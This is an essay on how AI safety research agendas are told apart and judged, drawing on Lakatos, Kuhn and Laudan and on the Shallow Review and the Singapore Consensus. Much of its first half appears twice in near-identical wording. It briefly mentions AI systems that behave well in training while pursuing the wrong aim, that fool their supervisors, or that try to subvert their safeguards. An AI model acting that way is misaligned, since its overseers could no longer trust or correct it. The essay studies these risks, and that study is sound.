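# How AI safety research agendas are told apart and judged in their early years

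## What a research agenda is, and how philosophers of science judge young ones

AI safety researchers try to prevent or reduce the harms AI systems cause. They usually describe their field as a set of research agendas, including interpretability, which is work on explaining what goes on inside a model; scalable oversight, which is the search for ways to supervise AI systems on work that people cannot easily check; and agent foundations, which is mathematical and philosophical work on reasoning, agency and goals. No agenda has solved its problem so far, and researchers have no agreed rule for what counts as progress before one does, or for where one agenda ends and the next begins.

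The boundary of the field is no clearer. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the simple view that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. They grant that the view is appealing but find it in tension with at least two trends in how safety researchers and organisations think and talk about their work. If practitioners do not consistently follow even this simple definition, they are unlikely to agree on finer divisions within the field.

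### The systems and the problem

Much of the research concerns language models. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values called weights. Its developers set the weights by training the model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. When the model processes a sentence, each layer of the network turns the previous layer's output into a new list of numbers. These lists are the model's internal activations. Anyone who runs the model on their own machine can print them, but nobody chose what they stand for, and working that out is a research problem.

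Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller and more selective set of examples, such as conversations in which an assistant answers helpfully. In training from human feedback, by contrast, people compare two answers from the model and mark the better one. A second network learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the language model so that the second network scores its answers highly. The method rewards whatever people judge to be good, even when they are wrong.

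The alignment problem is how to get an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including in situations that training did not cover. A system with the wrong aim may behave as well during training as one with the right aim, so good behaviour there does not show that the problem is solved. Many researchers worry most about systems more capable than any they can study now. They therefore often work with a proxy task, something measurable on today's models that stands in for a safety goal nobody can test yet.

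### What hangs on a boundary

In AI safety, a research agenda is a line of work that spans several papers, and often several organisations, and is held together by shared aims, methods, assumptions or people. The annual reviews that list these agendas have to adopt their own working definitions. An agenda usually comes with a theory of change, a stated chain of steps by which its success would make AI systems safer. Two groups may share some of these features but not others. They may want the same result but share no methods, or use the same tool for unrelated purposes. Whether they then have one agenda or two is a question of individuation, and it often has no obvious answer.

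People still have to decide where one agenda ends and another begins. A foundation that wants to diversify its grants needs to know which agendas are different. How broadly a laboratory defines "interpretability" in a job advertisement affects who applies, and how broadly an editor defines it affects who is chosen to referee a paper. The boundary matters most when a technique fails a fair test. If the technique was the whole agenda, the agenda has failed and people should move on, but if it was one of several methods, the agenda has lost only that method. Defenders and critics can agree about every experimental result and still disagree about whether the technique was the whole agenda.

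In older disciplines, journals and university departments do much to sort strong research agendas from weak ones, but AI safety developed partly without them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk from AI built their own intellectual ecosystem, leaving behind academia's drawbacks and perhaps some of its strengths.

### Kuhn's paradigms and Lakatos's programmes

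Philosophers of science have argued since the 1960s about how to judge a body of work that is larger than one theory and not yet finished. Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian of science, started the argument with *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Rationality*, he changed the unit being judged to one that survives minor changes of theory, so that he could tell a revision from a wholesale rejection.

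Thomas Kuhn described science in terms of paradigms. In a settled science, a paradigm gives scientists puzzles to solve and the means of solving them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*. Kuhn used the word in several senses. The widest, which he later renamed the "disciplinary matrix", is the whole network of theory, values and goals that guides a scientist's daily work, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A narrower sense is the exemplar, a concrete solved problem or experiment that others copy and vary. Kuhn thought that before a science has its first paradigm, rival schools each start from their own foundations and share no standard for a good result.

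This is a useful description of a young field, but it offers little help in choosing between the schools. It also may not apply well to AI safety. Kuhn was writing about the natural sciences, and he did not see the same pattern in the social sciences or the humanities. No one knows whether he would have seen it in a field whose goal is to make a technology safe.

Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher at the London School of Economics, wanted standards for choosing between paradigms. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, complained that Kuhn had made the change between paradigms a "mystical conversion" beyond the rules of reason. His own unit of analysis was the research programme, which has a hard core of assumptions that its members decide not to give up and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that they may change to save the core.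 The core of Newton's programme was the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. To predict anything about the night sky from those laws, an astronomer has to add auxiliary assumptions about the positions, masses and speeds of the bodies and about how the instruments work.

Suppose a programme's core and belt together predict an observation that does not occur. At least one of them must then be false, but logic alone does not determine which. Lakatos's rule is to keep the core and replace the belt. A programme also includes hints about what the new belt should look like, which he called its positive heuristic. For example, when a planet strays from its predicted path, astronomers would look for another body that could be pulling it.

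On its own, the rule would allow any amount of stubbornness, so Lakatos added a test. Each new version of the programme has to predict some new fact that neither its predecessor nor its rivals predicted, and some of those predictions have to come true. A programme is progressive if it meets both conditions, and degenerating if its changes only patch up failures or its new predictions keep turning out false. In the 1968 paper, new versions must always add content, but their predictions need to be confirmed only "intermittently". Lakatos says this word leaves room for dogmatic loyalty to a programme within the bounds of rationality.

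### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s Uranus was straying from the orbit that Newton's laws predicted, given the known planets. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England kept the laws and calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to cause the deviation. In September 1846 Johann Galle, at the Berlin observatory, looked where Le Verrier had told him to and found Neptune within about one degree of that position.

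Mercury's orbit also differed from predictions. Its closest point to the Sun moves forward faster than the pull of the other planets can explain, by about 43 seconds of arc a century on modern figures. In 1859 Le Verrier again proposed an unseen cause, this time a planet or a group of small bodies inside Mercury's orbit. Astronomers called the planet Vulcan, and several observers reported seeing it, but none of the sightings was confirmed. In 1915 Einstein accounted for the whole discrepancy with general relativity and no extra planet.

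In 1859, Le Verrier proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit. He had earlier explained irregularities in Uranus's orbit in the same way, and astronomers had then found Neptune. Both proposals kept Newton's laws as the core and changed only the belt of auxiliary assumptions around it. Both also predicted something astronomers could check with telescopes, so by Lakatos's test both added content. For a sensible observer in 1865, Neptune was, if anything, an excellent reason to support the Vulcan proposal. Nothing in the proposal's form showed that it was wrong, and the better explanation, general relativity, did not arrive until 1915.

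According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), Lakatos thought astronomers were right to keep Newton's theory in the meantime, even though it turned out to be wrong. In his lectures, he went further with an invented case. A planet strays from its predicted path, and a Newtonian proposes an unseen planet as the cause. If telescopes do not find it, he proposes that a cloud of cosmic dust hides it. If a satellite does not find the cloud, he blames the theory behind the satellite's instruments. Lakatos called this series of proposals an outstanding success, provided each step adds content and some steps are confirmed.

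Mercury's orbit also revealed a problem with Lakatos's test. He at first gave credit only for facts that nobody knew beforehand. Astronomers had known about the orbit for decades, so Einstein's explanation of it would not have counted. Lakatos later accepted an amendment from his colleague Elie Zahar, under which a known fact counts if the programme's core was not devised to explain it. The first successes of a young agenda are often explanations of known results, so judging them requires knowing what its founders were trying to explain when they developed its core idea.

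### How long to wait

Paul Feyerabend, Lakatos's friend and opponent, pointed out that the test has no time limit. Lakatos insisted that degenerating programmes can recover, so defenders of a failing programme can always ask for more time, and defenders of a young one can say it has hardly begun.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dilemma that Feyerabend raised for Lakatos's test of whether a research programme is degenerating. If scientists and funders apply the test strictly and drop every degenerating programme, they will end some that would have recovered, which is the mistake Lakatos accused Karl Popper of making. If the verdict doesn't oblige anyone to act, the test is hard to distinguish from "anything goes".

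Lakatos replied that he was offering appraisal, not advice. A philosopher can judge how a programme stands today without telling scientists or grant-giving agencies what to do about it. People may stay with a degenerating programme as long as they admit that its predictions failed or that it has stopped making new ones. This did not satisfy Feyerabend. In his surviving letters to Feyerabend, Lakatos cheerfully threatened demolition but did not work out an answer. Alan Musgrave, who co-wrote the encyclopedia's entry, attempted one in 1976, but the problem is still open according to the entry.

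The history of chemistry has a case that partly supports both men. In 1815 the English chemist William Prout claimed that the atomic weights of pure elements are whole numbers. Measurements kept contradicting him, and his followers kept blaming impure samples. In 1860 Jean Stas, who had spent years on the problem, declared the idea baseless. Ernest Rutherford's school found the explanation only after 1910. A chemically pure element can be a mixture of atoms of different weights, which no chemical method will separate. Lakatos held that there was never any reason to eliminate Prout's programme. He may be right, but a chemist who stuck with it in 1860 would have waited half a century for that explanation.

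The other case is more awkward for Lakatos, because he and a close disciple, Peter Urbach, applied his test carefully to a live dispute and got it wrong. In 1974 Urbach, with Lakatos's active help, judged that research explaining group differences in IQ by environment was degenerating compared with research explaining them by heredity. Thirteen years later James Flynn showed that measured IQ had risen steeply between generations of the same populations, which heredity could not explain. The environmental programme then overtook the hereditarian one.

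The reply about appraisal still has some value, because it requires the person asking for more time to produce a record of what the programme predicted and what came of it. That record helps a funder, but it doesn't settle whether to grant more time.

### Laudan: accepting an idea and working on it

Larry Laudan, an American philosopher of science, approached the decision more directly in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977). His large unit of analysis is the research tradition, a family of theories that share assumptions about what the world contains and how to study it. He distinguished between accepting a tradition and pursuing it, which Kuhn and Lakatos tended not to do. Accepting a tradition means treating its theories as the best available account of the world, while pursuing it means working on it because it is promising. *Rationally warranted promise*, a recent paper on when ideas deserve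 pursuit, builds on this distinction.

According to von Eckardt (1990), in *Some Remarks on Laudan’s Theory of Scientific Rationality*, Laudan held that it is rational to pursue a tradition if the problem-solving effectiveness of its theories over time gives it a higher rate of progress than any rival. For example, an old tradition might have solved ninety of a hundred recognised problems, but only one in the past five years, while a new one has solved eight, all in the past two years. A scientist can accept the old tradition and work on the new one without contradicting herself.

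This suits AI safety better than Lakatos's test does in one respect. AI safety agendas often aim at a method, and a method can be judged by whether it solves problems, even if it predicts no new facts. But counting solved problems is useful only with a list of recognised problems, like the hundred in my invented example, and a young field may have no such list. Newcomers also tend to take the easy problems first, so a fast start is weaker evidence than it seems.

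## What a research agenda is, and how philosophers of science judge young ones

AI safety is research on preventing or reducing the harms AI systems cause. Researchers usually describe the field as a set of research agendas. The many agendas include interpretability, the effort to explain what goes on inside a model; scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems on work that people cannot easily check; and agent foundations, mathematical and philosophical work on reasoning, agency and goals. Researchers have no agreed rule for where one agenda ends and the next begins, or for what counts as progress before an agenda has solved its problem, which none has done yet.

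The boundary of the field as a whole is also unclear. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, examine the simple view that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. They find the view appealing but in tension with at least two trends in how safety researchers and organisations think and talk about their work. If practitioners do not consistently follow even this simple definition, they are unlikely to agree on finer divisions within the field.

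### The systems and the problem

Much of the research concerns language models. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values called weights. Its developers set the weights by training it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. When the model processes a sentence, each layer turns the previous layer's output into a new list of numbers, called internal activations. Anyone who runs the model on their own machine can print these lists, but nobody chose what they represent, and working that out is a research problem.

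Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller and more selective set of examples, such as conversations in which an assistant answers helpfully. In training from human feedback, by contrast, people compare two answers from the model and mark the better one, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the developers then adjust the language model to produce answers that the second network scores highly. This method rewards answers that people judge to be good, even if those judgments are wrong.

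The alignment problem is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including in situations that training did not cover. Good behaviour during training does not show that a system has the right aim, because a system with the wrong aim may behave just as well there. Many researchers worry most about systems more capable than any they can study now, so they often work with a proxy task, which can be measured on today's models and stands in for a safety goal nobody can test yet.

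### What hangs on a boundary

In this field, a research agenda is a line of work that spans several papers, and often several organisations, and is held together by shared aims, methods, assumptions or people. The annual reviews that list agendas have to adopt their own working definitions. An agenda usually comes with a theory of change, a stated series of steps by which its success would make AI systems safer. Two groups may want the same result but share no methods, or use the same tool for unrelated purposes. Whether they have one agenda or two is a question of individuation, and it often has no obvious answer.

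People still have to decide where one research agenda ends and another begins. A foundation that wants to diversify its funding needs to know which agendas are different. A laboratory hiring for interpretability will get different applicants depending on how broadly it defines the word, and an editor who defines it more narrowly will pick different referees. The boundary matters most when a technique fails a fair test. If the technique was the whole agenda, the agenda has failed and people should move on, but if it was one of several methods, the agenda has lost only that method. Defenders and critics can therefore agree about every experimental result and still disagree about whether the agenda has failed.

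In an older discipline, journals and university departments do much of the sorting of research agendas, but AI safety developed partly without them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk from AI built their own intellectual ecosystem, leaving behind academia's drawbacks and perhaps some of its strengths.

### Kuhn's paradigms and Lakatos's programmes

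Philosophers of science have argued since the 1960s about how to judge unfinished bodies of work larger than a single theory. Thomas Kuhn, a physicist who became a historian of science, shaped this debate with *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Rationality* explains that he switched to a unit that survives minor changes of theory, so that he could tell a revision from a wholesale rejection.

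For Thomas Kuhn, a paradigm gives scientists in a settled science puzzles to solve and the means of solving them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*. Kuhn used the word in several senses. The widest, which he later renamed the "disciplinary matrix", covers the network of theory, values and goals that guides a scientist's daily work, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A narrower sense is the exemplar, a concrete solved problem or experiment that others copy and vary. Kuhn thought that before a science has its first paradigm, rival schools each begin from their own foundations and have no common standard for a good result.

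Kuhn's description of a young field is useful, but it offers little help to anyone who has to choose between the schools. It may also not transfer well to AI safety, because he was writing about the natural sciences and did not see the same pattern in the social sciences or the humanities. We don't know whether he would have seen it in a field concerned with making a technology safe.

Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher at the London School of Economics, wanted standards for choosing between paradigms. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, complained that Kuhn had made the change from one paradigm to another a "mystical conversion" beyond the rules of reason. Lakatos instead described science in terms of research programmes. A programme has a hard core of assumptions that its members decide not to give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary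 assumptions that they may change to save the core. The core of Newton's programme was the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. To predict anything about the night sky from those laws, an astronomer has to add auxiliary assumptions about the positions, masses and speeds of the bodies, and some theory of how the instruments work.

If a programme's core, C, and its belt, B1, together predict an observation that does not happen, then C and B1 are not both true, but the astronomer can blame either. Lakatos's rule is to keep C and replace B1 with a new belt, B2. A programme also includes hints about what B2 should look like, which he called its positive heuristic. One such hint is to look for another body that could be pulling on a planet when it strays from its predicted path.

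On its own, the rule would allow any amount of stubbornness, so Lakatos added a test. Each new version of the programme has to predict some fact that neither its predecessor nor its rivals predicted, and some of those predictions have to come true. A programme is progressive if it meets both conditions, and degenerating if its changes only patch up failures or its new predictions keep turning out false. In the 1968 paper, Lakatos requires every new version to add content but requires confirmation only "intermittently", and he admits that this word leaves room for dogmatic loyalty to a programme within the bounds of rationality.

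### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path calculated from Newton's laws and the known planets. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England both kept the laws and calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to cause the deviation. In September 1846 Johann Galle, at the Berlin observatory, found Neptune within about one degree of the position Le Verrier had given him.

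Mercury's orbit also differed from what astronomers expected. Its point nearest the Sun moves forward about 43 seconds of arc a century, on modern figures, beyond what the pull of the other planets can explain. In 1859 Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter as the cause, this time a planet or a group of small bodies inside Mercury's orbit. Astronomers called the planet Vulcan, and several observers reported seeing it, but none of the sightings was confirmed. In 1915 Einstein explained the discrepancy with general relativity, without an extra planet.

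In 1865, a sensible observer could not have told from the form of the Vulcan proposal that it would fail. Le Verrier had again changed the belt of auxiliary assumptions to protect the core, Newton's laws, by proposing an unseen planet, as he had with Neptune. Astronomers could check both predictions with telescopes, and both proposals added content by Lakatos's test. Neptune's discovery was, if anything, an excellent reason to back Vulcan. The better explanation of Mercury's orbit, general relativity, did not arrive until 1915.

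According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), Lakatos thought astronomers were right to keep Newton's theory at the time, even though it later turned out to be wrong. In his lectures he used an invented case in which a planet strays from its predicted path and a Newtonian astronomer proposes that an unseen planet is the cause. If telescopes do not find that planet, the astronomer proposes that a cloud of cosmic dust hides it. If a satellite does not find the cloud, the astronomer blames the theory behind the satellite's instruments. Lakatos called this an outstanding success, provided that every step makes new testable predictions and some of them are confirmed.

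Mercury also exposed a fault in the test. Lakatos at first gave credit only for facts that nobody knew beforehand. Astronomers had known about Mercury's orbit for decades, so Einstein would have received no credit for explaining it. Lakatos later accepted an amendment from his co-author Elie Zahar, under which a known fact counts if the programme's core was not devised to explain it. A young agenda's first successes are often explanations of known results, so judging them requires knowing what its founders were trying to explain when they developed the idea.

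### How long to wait

Lakatos's friend and opponent Paul Feyerabend pointed out the test's weakness, that it has no time limit. Lakatos insisted that degenerating programmes can recover, so defenders of a failing programme can always ask for more time. Defenders of a young one can do the same by saying that it has hardly begun.

Feyerabend posed a dilemma for Lakatos's test, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. If scientists and funders apply the test strictly and drop every programme that degenerates, they will abandon some that would have recovered. Lakatos had criticised the philosopher Karl Popper for standards that would throw out good science in this way. But if the verdict obliges nobody to do anything, the test is hard to distinguish from "anything goes".

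Lakatos replied that he was offering appraisal, not advice. He held that a philosopher can judge how a programme stands today without telling scientists or grant-giving agencies what to do about it. People may stay with a degenerating programme as long as they admit that its predictions failed or that it has stopped making new ones. Feyerabend did not accept this, and in his surviving letters to Feyerabend, Lakatos cheerfully threatens demolition but gives no worked-out answer. Alan Musgrave, who co-wrote the encyclopedia's entry, attempted an answer in 1976, but the entry still describes the problem as open.

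History partly supports both men. In 1815 the English chemist William Prout claimed that the atomic weights of pure elements are whole numbers. Measurements kept contradicting him, his followers kept blaming impure samples, and in 1860 the chemist Jean Stas concluded that the idea had no foundation. The explanation came only after 1910, when Ernest Rutherford's school found that a chemically pure element can be a mixture of atoms of different weights, which chemical methods do not separate. Lakatos held that there was never any reason to eliminate Prout's programme. He may have been right, but a chemist who stayed with it in 1860 would have waited half a century for that explanation.

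The other case is more awkward for Lakatos. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active help, judged that research explaining group differences in IQ by environment was degenerating by comparison with research explaining them by heredity. Thirteen years later James Flynn published evidence of large rises in IQ between generations of the same populations. Heredity could not explain these rises, and the environmental programme moved ahead. A verdict like Urbach's is a poor guide to which research to pursue over the next ten years, even if, as a defender can say, it was right for 1974 and later went out of date.

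The reply about appraisal still has some value because it requires anyone asking for more time to produce a record of what the programme predicted and what happened. That record helps a funder, but it does not settle the funder's decision.

### Laudan: accepting an idea and working on it

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the American philosopher of science Larry Laudan distinguished two attitudes a scientist can take to a research tradition, a family of theories with common assumptions about what the world contains and how to study it. A scientist who accepts a tradition treats its theories as the best available account of the world, while one who pursues it works on it because it is promising. *Rationally warranted promise*, a recent paper on when ideas deserve pursuit, builds on this distinction.

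*Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* (von Eckardt, 1990) gives a version of Laudan's view in which it is rational to pursue a tradition if it has a higher rate of progress than any of its rivals, where the rate is the problem-solving effectiveness of its theories over time. In an invented example, an old tradition has solved ninety of a hundred recognised problems, but only one in the past five years, while a new one has solved eight, all in the past two years. A scientist can accept the old tradition and work on the new one without contradicting herself.

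Judging agendas by the problems they solve suits AI safety better than Lakatos's test does in one respect. A safety agenda often aims at a method, and a method can solve problems even if it predicts no new facts. But counting solved problems works as a comparison between the two traditions only because both face the same hundred problems, and a young field may have no such list. Newcomers also tend to take the easy problems first, so a fast start is weaker evidence than it seems.

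Von Eckardt criticised the rule too, using the dispute over whether cognitive science was worth pursuing as her main case. Other philosophers have since proposed other grounds for judging whether a young agenda deserves more work. *Rationally warranted promise* lists an idea's empirical fertility, its conceptual viability, its potential coherence and certain epistemic values. It adds that explicit argument about how to choose among these criteria is rare.

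### The dispute over "pre-paradigmatic"

Alignment researchers often call their field pre-paradigmatic, meaning that they do not yet share a paradigm in Kuhn's sense. Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, described how this affects readers in a 2021 post on the Alignment Forum, a public site where such researchers post and discuss their work. He observed that readers guess how a new post fits into the field from the author's name and a few keywords, and so assign it to a school, such as Paul Christiano's kind of research or the work on embedded agency at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California. In complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how hard they are to compute, readers do not need the author's name, because a paper proves a lower bound or presents an algorithm, and anyone with basic training knows what such a result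 is for.

Shimi nevertheless doubted that the field should look for a single paradigm. Researchers could build one around a fundamental abstraction such as agency, hoping that understanding it would make the solution obvious, but that would take decades at best, and advanced AI may arrive sooner. They could instead settle on one definition of the problem, but that risks constraining it too early. He preferred to start from the simple request "make AIs well-behaved" and sort research into three categories: defining "AIs" or "well-behaved", exploring what a definition implies, and trying to solve the problem under a given pair of definitions. He admitted that some research, such as John Wentworth's on abstraction, fits none of them.

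One reader replied that being paradigmatic is a matter of degree and that Shimi's scheme was itself an attempt to make the field more paradigmatic, which Shimi largely conceded. Another doubted that anyone held the view Shimi was attacking, arguing that people who complain that a pre-paradigmatic field is confusing aren't necessarily demanding a paradigm soon. Shimi answered that he had heard the demand only in private conversation, so outsiders cannot check how common it was.

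Another objection is that the label circulates mainly on the forums of two overlapping movements, the rationalists, who want to improve human reasoning, and the effective altruists, who want to do the most good they can with their money and careers. A researcher who tests deployed systems for bias or security flaws may already have standard methods and venues, and can fairly question whether their own field lacks a paradigm. The label is also convenient for people inside the field, because nobody can fail shared standards that don't exist.

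Shazeda Ahmed and co-authors have studied the community around those forums as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. In a summary published by Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, for a talk by Ahmed, they name four places where the community sustains itself, which reinforce one another: web forums and career advising, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Their opening example is an undergraduate who joins a student group, follows forum debates about the future of humanity, takes a job building language models, and reads safety papers from the same forums in her spare time.

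When one network of people produces the research, forecasts the danger and runs the prizes, its approval of an agenda is weaker evidence than the approval of strangers would be. This doesn't show that the community's claims are false. Established venues may not be neutral either. The special issue of *First Monday* that examined the culture of AI safety was part of a broader discussion of AI and power. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes its editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, as arguing that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what mainstream computer science will publish. If they are right, a safety agenda that moved to mainstream journals would still face outside pressures, though different ones.

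## Sorting the field: annual reviews and publication records

Comparing safety agendas requires a list of them. The annual "Shallow review of technical AI safety", with editions for 2023, 2024 and 2025, is one attempt at such a list. Arb Research, a research consultancy, produced the latest edition. The reviewers call it shallow because they are not specialists in most of what they cover and spent only about two hours on each entry in 2025. It is still a useful test of how to tell agendas apart, because the team had to sort hundreds of papers and posts into categories and wrote down how it decided.

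### What the Shallow Review counts as an agenda

The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology* lists three things, any one of which can make a body of work an agenda: "Similar methods, similar aims, or something sociological about leaders and collaborators".

This loose definition covers very different kinds of work. The reviewers' example of a coherent agenda is the Circuits work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, where researchers try to work out the computations inside a network. At the other extreme, they put "iterative alignment", the routine adjustment of a model's outputs through further training. It has no leader, and the people who do it may not think of it as an agenda, though the reviewers estimate that they number more than 500 full-time staff. Counting agendas also means adding up entries of very unequal size. The 2025 list has 57 outputs under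 red-teaming, which means attacking current models to see what they do, and two under training models to explain their own workings.

The 2025 edition covers the year to 30 November 2025. The team gathered preprints that mentioned AI alignment, AI safety or "steerability" in the title or abstract, everything by about 120 safety researchers, every post on the Alignment Forum, posts about AI on the related forum LessWrong, several people's link collections and a lot of material from Twitter. This produced more than 3,000 links. A language model filtered them and assigned each a provisional agenda, but it left systematic gaps, so people went through the filtered links by hand and reclassified them. They kept about 800 links, in roughly 70 agendas, though elsewhere the same page gives lower figures of more than 2,000 links collected and about 700 kept. The agendas form a tree, but a paper or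 a person can appear on several branches.

The team divided the agendas among its members, who split some and merged others as they worked, and it warns that the result fits only its own year. Ten friends reviewed the draft, and the team asked 50 technical researchers to look at the parts they knew best. This is a sensible way to catch missing papers, but it is probably less good at catching badly drawn boundaries between agendas, since specialists will mostly check whether their own work is there. Some plain errors also got through. After publication, someone from AE Studio, a company with its own entry, pointed out that the three outputs listed there had correct links but invented titles, apparently written by a language model.

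The number of links is also a weaker measure of growth than it seems. It rose from about 200 in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. The reviewers estimate that the field grows by around 20 per cent a year, which would have taken 300 links to 360. The team says it looked harder for links, which presumably explains most of the remaining increase.

### Redrawing the tree

The biggest change in 2025 was to the top-level categories. The 2024 edition separated understanding existing models from controlling them, whereas the 2025 edition separates black-box work, which studies and adjusts a model's behaviour from outside, from white-box work, which uses the model's internal activations or weights.

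The old division sorted research by its purpose, and purposes overlap. According to a note in the 2024 edition, a lot of interpretability work aims at interventions for alignment or control, so the same project could go on either side. For example, the 2024 edition listed activation engineering, which changes a model's internal activations to steer what it writes, as a kind of control, and the 2025 edition listed it as a kind of interpretability, although the technique had stayed the same. The new categories also overlap. One entry on the black-box side, for steering a model while it runs, includes methods that manipulate the model's internal representations.

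The team also says that its agendas are now "less charisma-based and more about solution type". In 2024 several entries were named after a laboratory or its leading figures. Work that sets AI systems against each other, for instance, appeared under a Google DeepMind team and under two Anthropic researchers, Bowman and Perez. The 2025 list has an entry called "Debate", after the method. Naming agendas by method helps newcomers see what people are trying, and it lets an agenda stay on the list when its founder changes jobs. But the definition still mentions leaders and collaborators, which is necessary because in some cases they are most of what connects the work.

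Sorting by solution type can also divide work into narrow categories. The 2025 list has separate entries for pragmatic interpretability (using simple interpretability tools on concrete safety problems) and inoculation prompting (prompting mild misbehaviour in training to prevent worse behaviour later). It has no entry for scalable oversight, although the 2024 list had one.

The team also asked a language model to update the taxonomy from the papers upwards, and tried automated clustering, which groups similar texts without a preset list of categories. Neither gave good results. This doesn't establish that the agendas have no basis in the papers, because the team judged the output by its own sense of what the agendas are. Two of its three criteria, aims and people, may hardly show in a paper's wording, so a program could group texts by wording perfectly and still miss them.

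The reviewers admit to another bias, which matters more for young agendas. They tried to include early-stage work that is hard to describe, but say they mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning topics someone can already write a paper about. Agendas therefore tend to be missing from the list in their early years, when they are hardest to judge.

### Labels for problems and for optimism

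The reviewers also give each agenda labels that are independent of its place in the tree. One label is their best guess about which problems the agenda would affect if it succeeded. They took the problems from a list of 13 that David Dalrymple, now at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, published in August 2023 along with his hopes for solving them.

The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) lists 128 assignments of problems to research agendas, a little under two per agenda. Three problems account for 79 of them. Twenty-nine agendas address the risk that goals learned in training will not carry over correctly to new situations, 26 address a superintelligent system's ability to fool its human supervisors, and 24 address the difficulty of specifying human values. Only three agendas address the possibility that someone else will deploy an unsafe superintelligence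 first, and none addresses the worry that any plan good enough to prevent a catastrophe would be too complex for people to understand.

These numbers are a poor guide to which problems are neglected, and the zero does not show a funder the best place to spend money. The 2024 edition left out the problem of incomprehensible plans because it was largely outside the review's scope, and the zero in 2025 may have the same cause. The review also does not cover policy work, where one would expect to find most efforts to stop a rival deploying something unsafe. It counts agendas, so splitting one in two raises the total without anyone doing more research. The website also calls the problems "noncanonical" and says that each belongs to one particular view of the field.

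The other label comes from Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. His three-by-three grid sorts agendas by research approach and by level of optimism about the problem. Roughly, work aimed at the worst case has to succeed even if alignment is about as hard as possible, while more optimistic work can rely on things going reasonably well.

This label affects what counts as progress, so two groups can use the same technique in the same experiment and disagree about whether it worked. Suppose a new training method cuts a model's dangerous answers from five in a hundred to one. A group that expects ordinary difficulties would consider that a good result, but one that expects a clever system to look for the remaining gap may see almost no progress.

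Outsiders can easily get the label wrong, however. The researcher behind one agent foundations entry in the 2024 edition wrote that his work was "definitely not worst-case" but closer to pessimistic, and that he would remove one of the problems the reviewers had assigned to it. He is well placed to say what his work assumes, but not every researcher will read their entry and reply.

### Sorting by stage

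Other people have sorted the same research differently, for different reasons. In April 2025, more than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss priorities for technical safety research. The resulting *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) divides the research into assessing risks, developing systems that people can trust, and controlling systems after deployment. It is meant to help scientists talk to policymakers, and to identify results that competing companies and countries would gain from sharing, much as Boeing and Airbus share information about aviation safety.

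Arranging research by stage makes sense for that purpose, because a regulator can usually tell whether a system is already on the market but may not know whether a technique is white-box. But the arrangement separates things that researchers might keep together. Interpretability comes under development, as a way of verifying that a system meets its specification, while scalable oversight comes under control. A team that uses the same interpretability tool to test a model before release and to monitor it afterwards would be doing work that belongs in both parts.

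Song and colleagues acknowledge such overlaps, giving the example of an external filter that blocks questions about biological weapons. Building the filter is part of development if the filter belongs to the system, but if the system is the language model alone, the filter controls it from outside. (The caption mixes up the area numbers, but this is evidently the intended meaning.) The engineering is the same either way, but its category depends on what someone counts as part of the system.

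The Singapore document and the 2025 Shallow Review use the word "control" differently, so adding up "control research" from the two would combine different kinds of work. In the Singapore document, control includes monitoring the wider AI ecosystem and making society more resilient. In the Shallow Review, it is a much narrower agenda, whose researchers assume that a model may be trying to subvert its safeguards and look for ways to get useful work out of it anyway.

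An eight-member committee drafted the text and revised it after comments from the participants, so the word "consensus" doesn't imply agreement on the categories. Song and colleagues note that the researchers they drew on use "non-equivalent definitions and classification schemes", and don't claim that their own definitions are better.

### One aim, or several that conflict

Harding and Kirk-Giannini address what counts as AI safety by asking which definition of the field it would be best to have. They want one that explains why typical safety projects belong to one field and that helps reduce the harm AI systems cause. They think the simple view, which defines the field by its aim of reducing harm, meets both requirements better than the alternatives.

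One rival to the simple view limits the field to catastrophic risks, mainly from future systems, which makes research on bias, privacy and misinformation marginal. Another treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, with that discipline's methods, and leaves out philosophical arguments about whether almost any capable agent would have reasons to seek power. Those arguments have been central to the field since its early days. The simple view includes both kinds of work, and it can explain what the philosophical arguments have in common with technical work on detecting unusual inputs. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that if a narrow definition leads funders and policymakers to overlook research that would reduce harm, that is a practical reason to change it.

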